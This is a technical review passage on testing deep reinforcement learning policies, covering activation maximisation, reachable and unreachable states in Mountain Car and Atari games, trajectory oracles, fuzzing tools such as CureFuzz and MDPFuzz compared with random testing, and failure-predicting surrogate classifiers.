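A tester could also replace the learned generator with a software version of the game console. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) built an Atari simulator that supplies approximate gradients from the screen back to the console's 128 bytes of memory. Its screens matched those of a standard emulator pixel for pixel on all 64 games they tested. They have not used it to activate an agent's units, but a tester could connect it to an agent and search over the memory instead of the pixels. The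 real game program would then draw every frame, so the search could not exploit a generator's mistakes, but it could still set the memory to values that no sequence of moves produces.

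## Can an agent ever meet the state that was generated?

A generated state can look normal even if no trajectory reaches it. Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, is simple enough to show why. A car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak for it to drive straight up the hill on the right, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The state consists of the car's position, between −1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity, between −0.07 and 0.07, where negative means leftwards. The goal is a flag at position 0.5.

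Suppose the policy network has a first-layer unit whose pre-activation is the position minus 10 times the velocity. The gradient is (1, −10) everywhere, so gradient ascent raises the position and lowers the velocity until both reach their limits at (0.6, −0.07). The pre-activation there is 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, the highest value possible within the two ranges, so a solver would return the same state. In this state, the car is past the flag and moving left at top speed.

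### Why the car never gets there

The rules appear in the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, the documentation page for the widely used Gymnasium version. At each step, the policy chooses an action $a$, which is 0 to push left, 1 to coast or 2 to push right. With $x$ for position and $v$ for velocity,

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,(a_t - 1) - 0.0025\cos(3x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}.$$

Each run starts with the car at rest at a position between −0.6 and −0.4. It ends when the position reaches 0.5 or after 200 steps.

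The new position is the old position plus the new velocity, so the car can only cross 0.5 with a positive velocity. The run ends at that moment, so no run contains a car moving left beyond the flag. The optimiser's state, a car at 0.6 with a velocity of −0.07, would be impossible even if the run continued, because the car would have been at 0.67 one step earlier, which is outside the permitted range.

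A tester might try to fix this by requiring any car that is moving left to be short of the flag. The search would then settle at a position just below 0.5, still at top speed, with a pre-activation of about 1.2. That state is unreachable too, because the car needs room to accelerate. At best, a sequence of actions can turn the car just before the flag and push left all the way down. By the equations above, the pre-activation then peaks at about 0.57, near position 0.38.

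If the unit has a bias of −0.8, the optimiser still finds an input that activates it, with a value of 0.5. But the unit outputs zero in every run that the rules allow.

### When an unreachable state is still worth testing

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort states by how an agent could come to them. Their categories, applied to Mountain Car, are:

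| Kind of state | Who can get there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | The policy under test | At rest at −0.5, at the start of a run |
| Off-policy | Some other policy, but not this one | At rest against the left wall, if this policy never backs up that far |
| Unreachable | No policy, though the rules say what would happen next | Position 0.4, velocity −0.05 |

Witty and colleagues count a state as reachable only if some policy meets it with more than a small, fixed probability, so in a random environment the boundary between reachable and unreachable states depends on that threshold. Random pixels fall outside all three of their categories because the rules of a game do not define what follows from them, and they would not expect any agent to handle such inputs.

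They do think agents should handle many unreachable states. Their example is Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player earns points for travelling along each line segment of a grid for the first time. They wrote their own version of the game so they could edit it, and filled in one segment before play began. No normal run starts that way, and the change leaves the player at least as close to finishing the level as in a normal start. Yet a trained deep Q-network earned roughly a tenth of its usual reward.

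This is good evidence that the network had not learned the game in a general way. It is weaker evidence about normal play, where the segment is never filled in at the start. The result matters more if the agent may be used under different conditions. Witty and colleagues advise choosing edits that match the variation a tester expects. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that training on more of the reachable states also helps in unreachable ones, because the policy is then less likely to rely on coincidental features such as background colour.

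The Amidar edit works as a test because a person chose one meaningful change and could say what should happen afterwards. An optimiser instead changes whatever raises the activation. In the default version that Witty and colleagues built, all five enemies follow a timetable, so the elapsed time determines their positions. A generator like that of Rupprecht and colleagues could produce a screen that puts each enemy in a spot it really visits, but in a combination that never occurs in the timetable. A person looking at the screen would see nothing wrong.

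### Frames that have to agree

Atari agents usually receive four frames at once because a single frame doesn't show which way anything is moving. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), the four frames contain 28,224 numbers in total. In a real game of Pong, the frames might show the ball in columns 20, 24, 28 and 32. An optimiser that treats the frames as separate sets of pixels could put the ball in columns 20, 60, 24 and 50, a sequence that could not occur in a real game even though each frame could.

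Mountain Car has a version of this that is easy to calculate. Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020), in *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, tested two networks, one of which takes the state before an action and the state after it. If the car is at rest at −0.5, the three actions lead to positions of about −0.501, −0.500 and −0.499, each with its own velocity. Those are the only states that can follow. (On the first step, the network simply receives the starting state twice.)

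A unit in such a network might compute the later position minus the earlier one. An optimiser that sets both positions freely could raise the unit to 1.8 by moving the car from one end of the track to the other in a single step. In the real environment, the speed limit keeps the difference at 0.07 or less.

When the rules are known, the tester can search over only the earlier state and the action, then calculate the later state. The later state will then always follow from the earlier state and the action, though the earlier state may itself be unreachable. For a video game, the tester would need the game program to calculate the next frame.

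### Policies with memory

A policy with memory carries some activations forward from one step to the next, so its response depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Take a memory unit that computes

$$m_t = 0.5\,m_{t-1} + x_t,$$

where the input $x_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and the memory starts at zero. A single input can raise the unit to 1 at most. Three inputs of 1 in a row raise it to 1, 1.5 and then 1.75. If the threshold is 1.6, a search over one input will always fail, although a sequence of three succeeds.

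The tester could instead let the optimiser set the earlier memory too. Setting $m_{t-1}$ to 10 gives an activation of 6, but this memory stays below 2 for every sequence of inputs, so the unreachable part of the state is now the memory rather than the screen.

### Judging what the agent does

Even if the generated state is reachable, the tester needs an oracle, and a state has no label as a photograph of a dog does. When the car is at rest in the valley, for example, a push in either direction can begin a successful run. Trujillo and colleagues point out that these systems can have a range of correct behaviours, some better than others.

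A single poor action may not matter. Each step in Mountain Car gives a reward of −1, so a wrong push that delays the car by four steps might change the return from −110 to −114. Conversely, a policy can make pushes that each seem defensible and still leave the car in the valley after 200 steps, and this failure can only be seen by looking at the whole trajectory.

Testers of policies therefore usually judge trajectories. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, define a test case as a starting state plus a key that fixes every random event in the simulator. The tester runs the policy $\pi$ from that state, and the oracle passes or fails the resulting trajectory:

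$$O(x, \pi) = TC(\mathrm{exec}(x, \pi)), \qquad x = (s_0, \mathrm{key}),$$

where $TC$ returns 1 if the trajectory breaks a stated rule and 0 otherwise.

A run may still fail because of its starting state. If a game character is already falling into a pit, every policy fails, so the failure is not evidence of a flaw in the policy being tested. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which tested agents on Super Mario Bros., calls a state "bad" if every policy is practically certain to end in a safety violation from there. Its test suites leave out bad states and concentrate on "boundary states", where a safe way forward still exists but one wrong action can lead to a bad state.

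Betten and colleagues keep a test only if at least one policy from a chosen set passes it, which proves that the test has a solution. With five policies in the set, each candidate test takes five runs. The filter also discards any solvable test that all five policies fail, and those tests may be among the most informative.

A tester who uses the return as the oracle, because the simulator already calculates it, can miss unsafe behaviour. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separate "reward faults", where the return is too low, from "functional faults", where the agent enters an unsafe state. A driverless car that ignores stop signs arrives sooner and may earn a higher return, so the tester has to write down the safety rules separately.

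Metamorphic testing partly compensates for the missing label. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Gimitest* of an agent landing a spaceship, which should use more thrust if gravity doubles. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) applies similar relations to states and actions without assuming that any particular action is correct. Gross and colleagues warn that many such relations are too trivial or too loose to reveal faults.

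Randomness increases the testing required. If an action has a one-in-ten chance of producing a certain outcome, a tester must repeat it 22 times to have a 90% chance of seeing that outcome at least once. Fixing the random key, as Betten and colleagues do, makes each verdict repeatable but tests only one sequence of random outcomes.

### Starting a simulator from the generated state

A trajectory-based oracle needs a simulator that can start from the generated state, and Gross and colleagues report that most environments don't let the tester specify one. Mountain Car lets the tester change the range of starting positions, but the starting velocity is always zero. To start at position 0.4 with velocity −0.05, a tester would have to overwrite the simulator's variables. Gimitest makes this easier by wrapping the environment's reset function, so the tester's code can set the state at the start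 of each run.

Overwriting variables can start a run in a state where it should already have ended. Under the documented rules, a run ends at any position of 0.5 or more, and the documentation for Gym, the library that Gymnasium replaced, warns that steps taken after the end may return undefined results. A run that starts at (0.6, −0.07) could therefore produce a meaningless trajectory.

Generated screens are harder still, because a picture isn't a complete state. A Seaquest frame shows the oxygen meter and the enemies, but not the game's internal counters or its next random number. Several states can share one picture and lead to different outcomes. The tester can feed the picture to the policy and read off one action, but can't find out what would happen next without the rest of the state.

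### Searching over starting states and settings

The simplest repair is to let the search change only what a real run can vary. In Mountain Car, that is the starting position. The search becomes

$$\max_{s_0 \in S_0} \; \max_{t} \; h(\theta, s_t),$$

where $S_0$ is the set of permitted starting states and the simulator and policy produce every later state $s_t$. Any state that this search finds is on-policy, and the run that contains it can go straight to the oracle.

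If the policy always makes the same choice in the same state, the starting position determines the whole run. A tester could run the policy from 1,000 evenly spaced positions between −0.6 and −0.4 and record each unit's highest activation. This would take at most 200,000 simulator steps and require no gradients. Units that stay inactive in every run are probably inactive in normal use, although a narrow range of starting positions that activates them could lie between the samples.

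Larger environments have more settings to vary. With Gimitest, GPT-4 read the source code of Cartpole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, identified parameters such as gravity, the cart's mass and the pole's length, and wrote tests that changed them. Every resulting state is reachable under the changed settings, but the settings may be unrealistic, so the tester has to decide which settings the agent could meet.

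This search usually loses the main advantage of activation maximisation, its use of gradients, because most simulators can't supply them. The tester has to run a complete trajectory to score each candidate. With only a few settings to adjust, the search also has little control over the states it reaches. It may never produce the particular arrangement of enemies that a unit responds to, even if that arrangement occurs in play.

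### Searching over sequences of actions

Testers have more control if they choose the agent's actions. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* starts with a depth-first search, which tries one action after another and backtracks whenever it reaches an unsafe state, until it finds a sequence that completes the task. The tester replays part of that sequence to bring the agent to a chosen state, then lets the policy take over. The state is known to be reachable because the replayed actions lead to it, and the simulator doesn't have to support starting there.

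A tester could run a similar search with a unit's activation as the score. In Mountain Car, it would find the trajectory that turns back just before the flag, and it would never produce a state where the car is past the flag and moving left. But three actions over 200 steps give about 3 × 10<sup>95</sup> possible sequences, so the search has to rely on good guesses about which beginnings are promising. In a random environment, replaying the same actions may also lead to a different state.

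The states it finds may be off-policy, since the policy under test might never choose the actions that lead to them. Zolfagharian and colleagues call an episode valid if every state in it is reachable, and executable if the agent would also choose each of its actions. A failure from an off-policy state is still relevant if something outside the agent's control, such as a gust of wind or a human driver who hands over the wheel, could put the agent in that state.

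Witty and colleagues describe easier ways to get off-policy states: take a few random actions, start from a state in a person's game, or take over partway through another agent's run. None of these methods targets a particular unit, but a tester can generate many states and keep the ones that activate it. If the policy has memory, the tester must also feed it every frame of the replay. Its memory will then reflect actions it might never have chosen, so the memory may be off-policy too.

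### Optimising a whole trajectory

The remaining fix keeps the gradient by replacing the environment with a neural network that imitates it. Lee Sharkey and his collaborators built such a system for CoinRun. Their draft, *Saliency as causality*, seems not to have appeared in finished form, but Sharkey also presented the work in the slides by Chiswick and colleagues.

The system is a variational autoencoder whose decoder contains the agent. From a latent vector $z$, it produces a frame, the agent chooses an action, and a recurrent network with 1,024 units produces the next frame in response. This repeats for the whole sequence. The agent's weights stay fixed while the simulator learns. Once it has learned, the gradient of a unit's activation can pass back through the agent and the simulator, step by step, to the latent vector. With $o_t$ for the frame at step $t$ and $m_t$ for the agent's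 memory, a search for one unit could take the form

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \sum_{t} h\big(\theta, o_t(z), m_{t-1}(z)\big).$$

Each frame must follow from the previous ones according to the simulator, and the memory builds up from what the agent has received, so the optimiser can no longer produce four unrelated frames or an arbitrary memory.

The slides show sequences optimised for a high or low predicted return, for a return that rises or falls halfway through, for particular series of actions, and for the highest and lowest activation of one memory unit. Trajectory-level activation maximisation therefore works in the sense that the search can change the quantity it targets. To check the simulator, the researchers replaced the agent with an untrained one and then with a program that always jumps right, and the game's behaviour stayed roughly realistic. This suggests that the simulator had learned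 something about CoinRun itself, beyond the habits of one agent.

They also edited the agent's memory. Whenever the memory moved in the direction associated with buzzsaws, they moved it in the direction associated with boxes, which are safe to land on. The agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often, according to the draft, but the statistics are still missing.

The researchers studied only the agent's memory and suggest extending the analysis to its other layers. They also suggest using the simulator to find bad behaviour and retrain the agent, and making a future agent's own model of the world part of the simulator.

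The simulator was limited even for CoinRun. The team turned off the background images to simplify the task, and a model of that size seemed too small to simulate CaveFlyer, a game with richer dynamics. The agent always took its most likely action, so the sequences leave out anything it does only occasionally. Some sequences also continued after the agent had reached the coin, where a real run ends. This is the same mistake as in Mountain Car, but here it came from the simulator, and optimisation may well favour such errors if they raise the target value.

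A tester would therefore want to repeat each optimised trajectory in the real game before counting a failure. Neither the draft nor the slides describe doing this, and it would be awkward with CoinRun's random levels. The tester would have to find or build a level that matches the generated frames, then check that the agent takes the same actions and that the unit still activates.

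## Does activating more of a policy's neurons reveal its failures?

There is little direct evidence on this question. Neuron coverage was a poor guide to errors in image classifiers, but this may not hold for policies, whose failures can build up over many steps. Two studies measured neuron coverage in policies, one on Mountain Car and the other on Super Mario Bros., but neither used activation maximisation. Most other researchers who test policies ignore the neurons and search for failures directly.

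### Coverage and reward on Mountain Car

Trujillo and colleagues trained two deep Q-networks to drive the car to the flag. Model A has four hidden layers and receives the states before and after an action. Model B has two hidden layers and receives only the current state. Each model trained in five stages of 1,000 episodes, where an episode is one run. After every training episode in which the car reached the flag, the researchers ran 20 test episodes. They recorded which units had been active at any point so far, both in the whole network and in each layer:

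| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage in training | 95% | 86% |
| Drop in coverage from training to testing | 45% | 30% |
| Number of test episodes | 37,260 | 74,240 |
| Test episodes that reached the flag | 42% | 77% |
| Correlation between coverage and reward | −0.06 | −0.56 |

The model with higher coverage in training did much worse in testing than Model B. But Model B had higher coverage during testing, so looking only at that phase would support the opposite conclusion. Model B also ran twice as many test episodes, which gave its units more chances to activate. The models differ in their inputs and number of layers too, and comparing two networks on one task can't separate the effect of coverage from these differences. Trujillo and colleagues don't give the threshold at which they counted a unit as active.

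The correlations varied by layer, from −0.36 to 0.02 in Model A and from −0.62 to −0.12 in Model B. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that coverage mainly reflects exploration. An agent that tries many actions visits many states and activates many units, but most of those actions don't help it reach the flag. As training continues, the agent explores less and earns more, so coverage may fall while reward rises even if neither affects the other.

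Episode length could have a similar effect. A failed episode lasts 200 steps, while a successful one might last 110. If an episode's coverage includes every unit that was active at any step, failed episodes will tend to have higher coverage simply because they are longer.

Trujillo and colleagues wanted a measure that rises with reward, so they took the negative correlations as evidence against coverage. But if high-coverage episodes tend to earn low rewards, as in Model B, favouring such episodes might be a good way for a tester to find failures. The data can't establish that either, because the policy was still changing during training and a low reward isn't always a fault. A proper test would run test sets of equal size but different coverage on one fixed, trained policy and count the failures.

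### Choosing tests with a learned model of the game

Tappler and Lorber (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, came closer to such a test. They used model learning to build a Markov decision process, which lists the states of an environment, the actions available in each state and the probability of each possible next state. They selected sets of test cases from this model by several methods, ran them on an agent that plays Super Mario Bros., and compared the sets by efficiency and by how many units they activated.

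Such a model can help a tester decide where to test further. In a hypothetical case where Mario falls into a pit after three in ten jumps from one ledge but none from another, the tester can run more tests from the first ledge.

Tappler and Lorber found that selecting tests intelligently revealed more failures but did not necessarily produce high neuron coverage, so high coverage is not necessary for finding failures in this agent. High coverage could still be useful, because they selected the tests from the model of the game and did not try to activate particular units.

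Failures can be concentrated in a few situations, so it matters a great deal which situations are tested. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* tested agents on the second level of the same game, and even the safest agent failed almost every time from several of the boundary states. A tester who looked only at that agent's average failure rate would miss this.

### CureFuzz: searching for unfamiliar situations

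Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, means automatically running a program on many altered inputs and watching for failures. For a policy, the input is usually a starting situation, such as the positions of the cars on a road.

CureFuzz, which He, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, favours situations that lead to unfamiliar states. It measures familiarity with two small networks that are separate from the policy. One has random weights that never change. The other, the predictor, learns to reproduce the fixed network's output on every state that the tests visit. The novelty of a run is the predictor's average squared error:

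$$i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\|F(s_t) - P(s_t)\right\|^2,$$

where $F$ is the fixed network, $P$ is the predictor and $s_1$ to $s_T$ are the states in the run.

After thousands of Mountain Car runs, the fixed network might output 0.62 for a car at rest in the valley and the predictor 0.61, a squared error of 0.0001. For a car moving fast near the left wall, a state few runs have reached, the outputs might be 0.15 and 0.55, an error of 0.16. As more tests reach that state, the predictor learns to match the fixed network there and the error shrinks. The fixed network's outputs have no meaning of their own. They serve only as training targets, so that the predictor's errors show which states it has rarely been trained on.

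The program then works as follows:

1. Run the agent from random starting situations, for up to two hours, to build a collection of seeds.
2. Give each seed a score, called its energy.
3. Choose a seed at random, with a probability proportional to its energy, and change it slightly.
4. Run the agent from the new situation and train the predictor on the states it visits.
5. If the agent crashes, record the failure. Otherwise, keep the new situation as a seed if its novelty passes a threshold or its return is lower than the original seed's.
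6. Go back to step 2 until 12 hours have passed.

A seed's energy is

$$E = e^{-\alpha r} + e^{\beta i} + \gamma d,$$

where $r$ is the return, $i$ is the novelty and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. To calculate $d$, the program alters the seed slightly and measures how far apart the two runs end. The formula therefore favours situations in which the agent does badly, visits unfamiliar states or is sensitive to small changes. "Crash" here means a serious failure, such as a collision or a fall, and a low return alone doesn't count.

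Neuron coverage also rewards novelty, but only the first time a unit passes its threshold. After every unit has done so, CureFuzz's score can still distinguish a slightly unfamiliar run from a very unfamiliar one. However, the score measures how new a situation is to the tester, and the agent may have seen that situation many times in training.

He, Yang and colleagues compared CureFuzz with two earlier tools. MDPFuzz, introduced by Pang and colleagues in 2022, estimates how likely each sequence of states is, given those already seen, and favours unlikely ones. G-Model uses a diffusion model to generate new situations. The table gives the average number of crashes over five runs, including runs of CureFuzz without its novelty score:

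| Task | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, agent trained by reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| Driving, agent trained to imitate an expert | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Several agents moving to landmarks | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

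CureFuzz found the most crashes on four of the five tasks. On the landmark task, G-Model found more by concentrating on positions near the edge of the permitted area, while CureFuzz's crashes were more spread out. Without its novelty score, CureFuzz found fewer crashes on every task, and fewer than MDPFuzz on all but the walking robot. This is much better evidence for novelty than a comparison of complete tools, because the rest of the program stayed the same.

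The researchers also used the crashes CureFuzz had found to repair the aircraft network. They worked out by hand what it should have done in those situations and retrained it on the answers. When they ran CureFuzz again, it found 73% fewer crashes. They repaired only this network, which had learned from labelled examples rather than by reinforcement learning.

### Random testing as a rival

CureFuzz looks less impressive in a later comparison. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave five fuzzers and random testing 12 hours each on the same three agents, and repeated every experiment five times. They counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded from the same starting situation, which rules out impossible tasks. The table shows the average number of failures, with the share of tests that failed in brackets:

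| Method | Mountain Car | Walking robot | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz, updated version | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |

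SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it resembles earlier ones, while QDFuzz looks for failures that differ in behaviour.

Random testing found more failures than CureFuzz on all three tasks, although the driving results were close and CureFuzz's varied widely between runs. On Mountain Car, CureFuzz's tests were more likely to fail than random ones, but it completed only about 86,000 tests against 627,000. On the walking robot, it completed about 87,000 tests against 445,000, and a smaller share of its tests failed. Kang and colleagues attribute its low speed to training its novelty networks. CureFuzz's total of 1,000 failures on the walking robot hardly varied between runs and equals the number of starting seeds, so the set-up may have limited it to one failure per seed.

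MDPFuzz's improvement since the earlier comparison is probably due in large part to the change of version. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) re-examined the original tool and, according to Kang and colleagues, found that simpler rules often worked better than coverage guidance. That coverage measured sequences of states, not neurons, but the finding is another reason to doubt that reaching something new is a good enough goal by itself.

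Kang and colleagues also blame state coverage for SeqDivFuzz's poor results. On the walking robot, though, its main problem was that it ran slowly. It completed only 7,413 tests there, 60 times fewer than random testing, and its failure rate was not far below that of random testing.

Testers also learn less than the failure counts suggest. Kang and colleagues treat two failures as different if the starting situation or the trajectory differs. On Mountain Car, only the starting position varies, and when they grouped similar starting positions, random testing's 5,731 failures fell into just two groups. CureFuzz did better on the driving task, where its failures came from an average of 12 groups of starting situations, compared with four for MDPFuzz and two for random testing. MDPFuzz's failures on that task fell into only two groups of behaviour, compared with six for random testing.

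Which result matters more depends on the tester's goal. A tester who wants to estimate how often an agent fails should use random tests drawn from realistic conditions. Repairing an agent requires a variety of failures, and Kang and colleagues found that retraining on failures from diversity-oriented methods improved robustness most. The methods rarely found failures from the same starting situations, which is a good reason to use more than one.

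### Looking for important or difficult situations

Other methods use knowledge of the task. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, rank each state by how much the agent's choice there affects its chance of staying safe:

$$\mathrm{rank}(s) = \max_{a,\,a'} \big(p(s,a) - p(s,a')\big),$$

where $p(s,a)$ is the best achievable probability of staying safe after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If braking leaves a 99% chance of safety and accelerating leaves 40%, the state scores 0.59, and the tester checks it before states where every action is equally safe.

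This resembles the search for critical states in Atari games by Rupprecht and colleagues, but the probabilities come from a model of the environment instead of the agent's own Q-values. An agent that has never learned that hitting a pedestrian is dangerous may have similar Q-values for braking and accelerating when one is ahead, so a search based on Q-values would miss that state. With an accurate model, the ranking would still include it. The tester can even prove an agent safe without testing every decision, by assuming the worst about the untested ones. However, the method requires a model of the environment, which is hard to obtain when the environment is complex.

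Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ask the tester to identify the hardest settings in advance, such as a high initial speed for a lunar lander. Their program tries those first, then spreads the remaining tests evenly over the other settings. This took less than half the effort of random testing.

Lin and colleagues designed the method for well-trained agents, whose rewards do little to guide a search. In Cart Pole, for example, every successful run earns the same reward, so a tester can't use the reward to tell which run came closest to failure. This is the best argument for examining the policy's activations, which still differ between successful runs. Some of those differences might give early warning of a failure, but the tester would first have to find units whose activity is related to failure, because activating an arbitrary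 unit gives no such warning.

A policy can also perform poorly without crashing. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a CureFuzz session to train a second agent, the challenger, and reports every starting situation from which the challenger earns a higher return than the original policy. Its tool, Delta, found an average of 2,518 such cases per environment, 50.2% more than the methods it was compared with. Unlike a disagreement between DeepXplore's classifiers, a difference in returns shows which network did better. By default, Delta counts any improvement in return, however small, so many of these cases may not be worth fixing.

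### Maximising a prediction of failure

Running a simulator is often the slowest part of testing, so some testers train a classifier to predict the outcome. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, train a classifier on the agent's training episodes, each labelled as a success or a failure. Its input is the environment's configuration, which in a parking task includes the car's starting position, its heading and which spaces are occupied. Their tool, Indago, searches for configurations that maximise the predicted chance of failure and runs the agent only on the most promising ones. It found 50% more failures than an earlier method that generated many configurations at random and selected those with the highest predictions.

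Indago's search is close to activation maximisation, but the target is the classifier's output instead of a hidden unit in the policy. That output is a direct prediction of failure, whereas a high activation in a hidden unit may have nothing to do with failure. Indago decides which settings to change using saliency, which measures how strongly each setting affects the prediction. The inputs have to satisfy the same constraints as in training, so the simulator can start from every configuration the search produces.

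Tchuenkam and Nguena Timo (2025), in *Test Generation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Using LRP-Guided Mutation of Classified Configurations*, use a similar classifier but a different way of identifying the settings that matter. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the classifier's output and divides it among the units in the previous layer according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until every input has a share. In a common version of the rule, unit $i$ receives

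$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{h_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k h_k w_{kj}}\,R_j,$$

where $h_i$ is its activation, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the share already assigned to unit $j$.

Suppose a parking configuration has a failure score of 0.8, and the only two inputs, the car's heading and its distance from the target, contribute 3 and 1 to that output's weighted sum. The score is split in proportion, so the heading receives 0.6 and the distance 0.2. The heading accounts for most of the prediction, so it is the natural setting for the tester to vary. A gradient instead measures how much a small change in each setting would alter the prediction.

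Tchuenkam and Nguena Timo then generate new configurations by mutation. On a parking task and a humanoid robot, their configurations were harder and more diverse than those from existing approaches, and made the agents fail more often.

The method examines the activations and weights of the failure classifier, not those of the policy. The relevance scores explain why the classifier predicts a failure, which may not be why the policy fails. For example, if an agent often hit parked cars early in training but later learned to avoid them, a classifier trained on those early failures might still give parked cars a high relevance. Running the agent would show that the prediction was wrong, but it would reveal nothing about the policy's hidden units. The method's success is therefore not evidence that activating those hidden units helps find failures.

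### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared activation maximisation on a policy's hidden units with these methods, using the same policies and budget. None of the six methods in Kang and colleagues' benchmark targets activations. Kang and colleagues mention a related approach that follows gradients to make an agent's best action less probable, but it works on the policy's outputs, and they did not include it in their experiments.

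One reason for the gap may be that researchers developed most of their tools for networks that make a single decision. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) covered 18 papers in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* and observed that most work on verifying neural networks deals with single calls to the network, as in image classification, and ignores the sequence of decisions a policy makes.

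The benchmark's run times suggest that activation maximisation would have the best chance in slow simulators. Random testing completed a Mountain Car run about every 0.07 seconds, but a driving run only every 18 seconds. If calculating gradients added one second to each test, the tester would complete 94% fewer runs of Mountain Car, and the tests would have to fail more than 15 times as often as random ones to find the same number of failures. In the driving simulator, the same delay would reduce the number of runs by only about 5%. Reading a unit's activation during a run is much faster than calculating gradients, so a search that only ranks completed runs by activation would lose less time.

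A researcher could test this simply by replacing CureFuzz's novelty score with the activation of chosen hidden units, keeping everything else the same, and counting the distinct failures on one fixed policy. The researcher would compare the results with those from the original CureFuzz, random testing, and a version that targets randomly chosen units. The last comparison is needed because any new score might lead the search to unfamiliar situations, whether or not the chosen units had anything to do with the failures.
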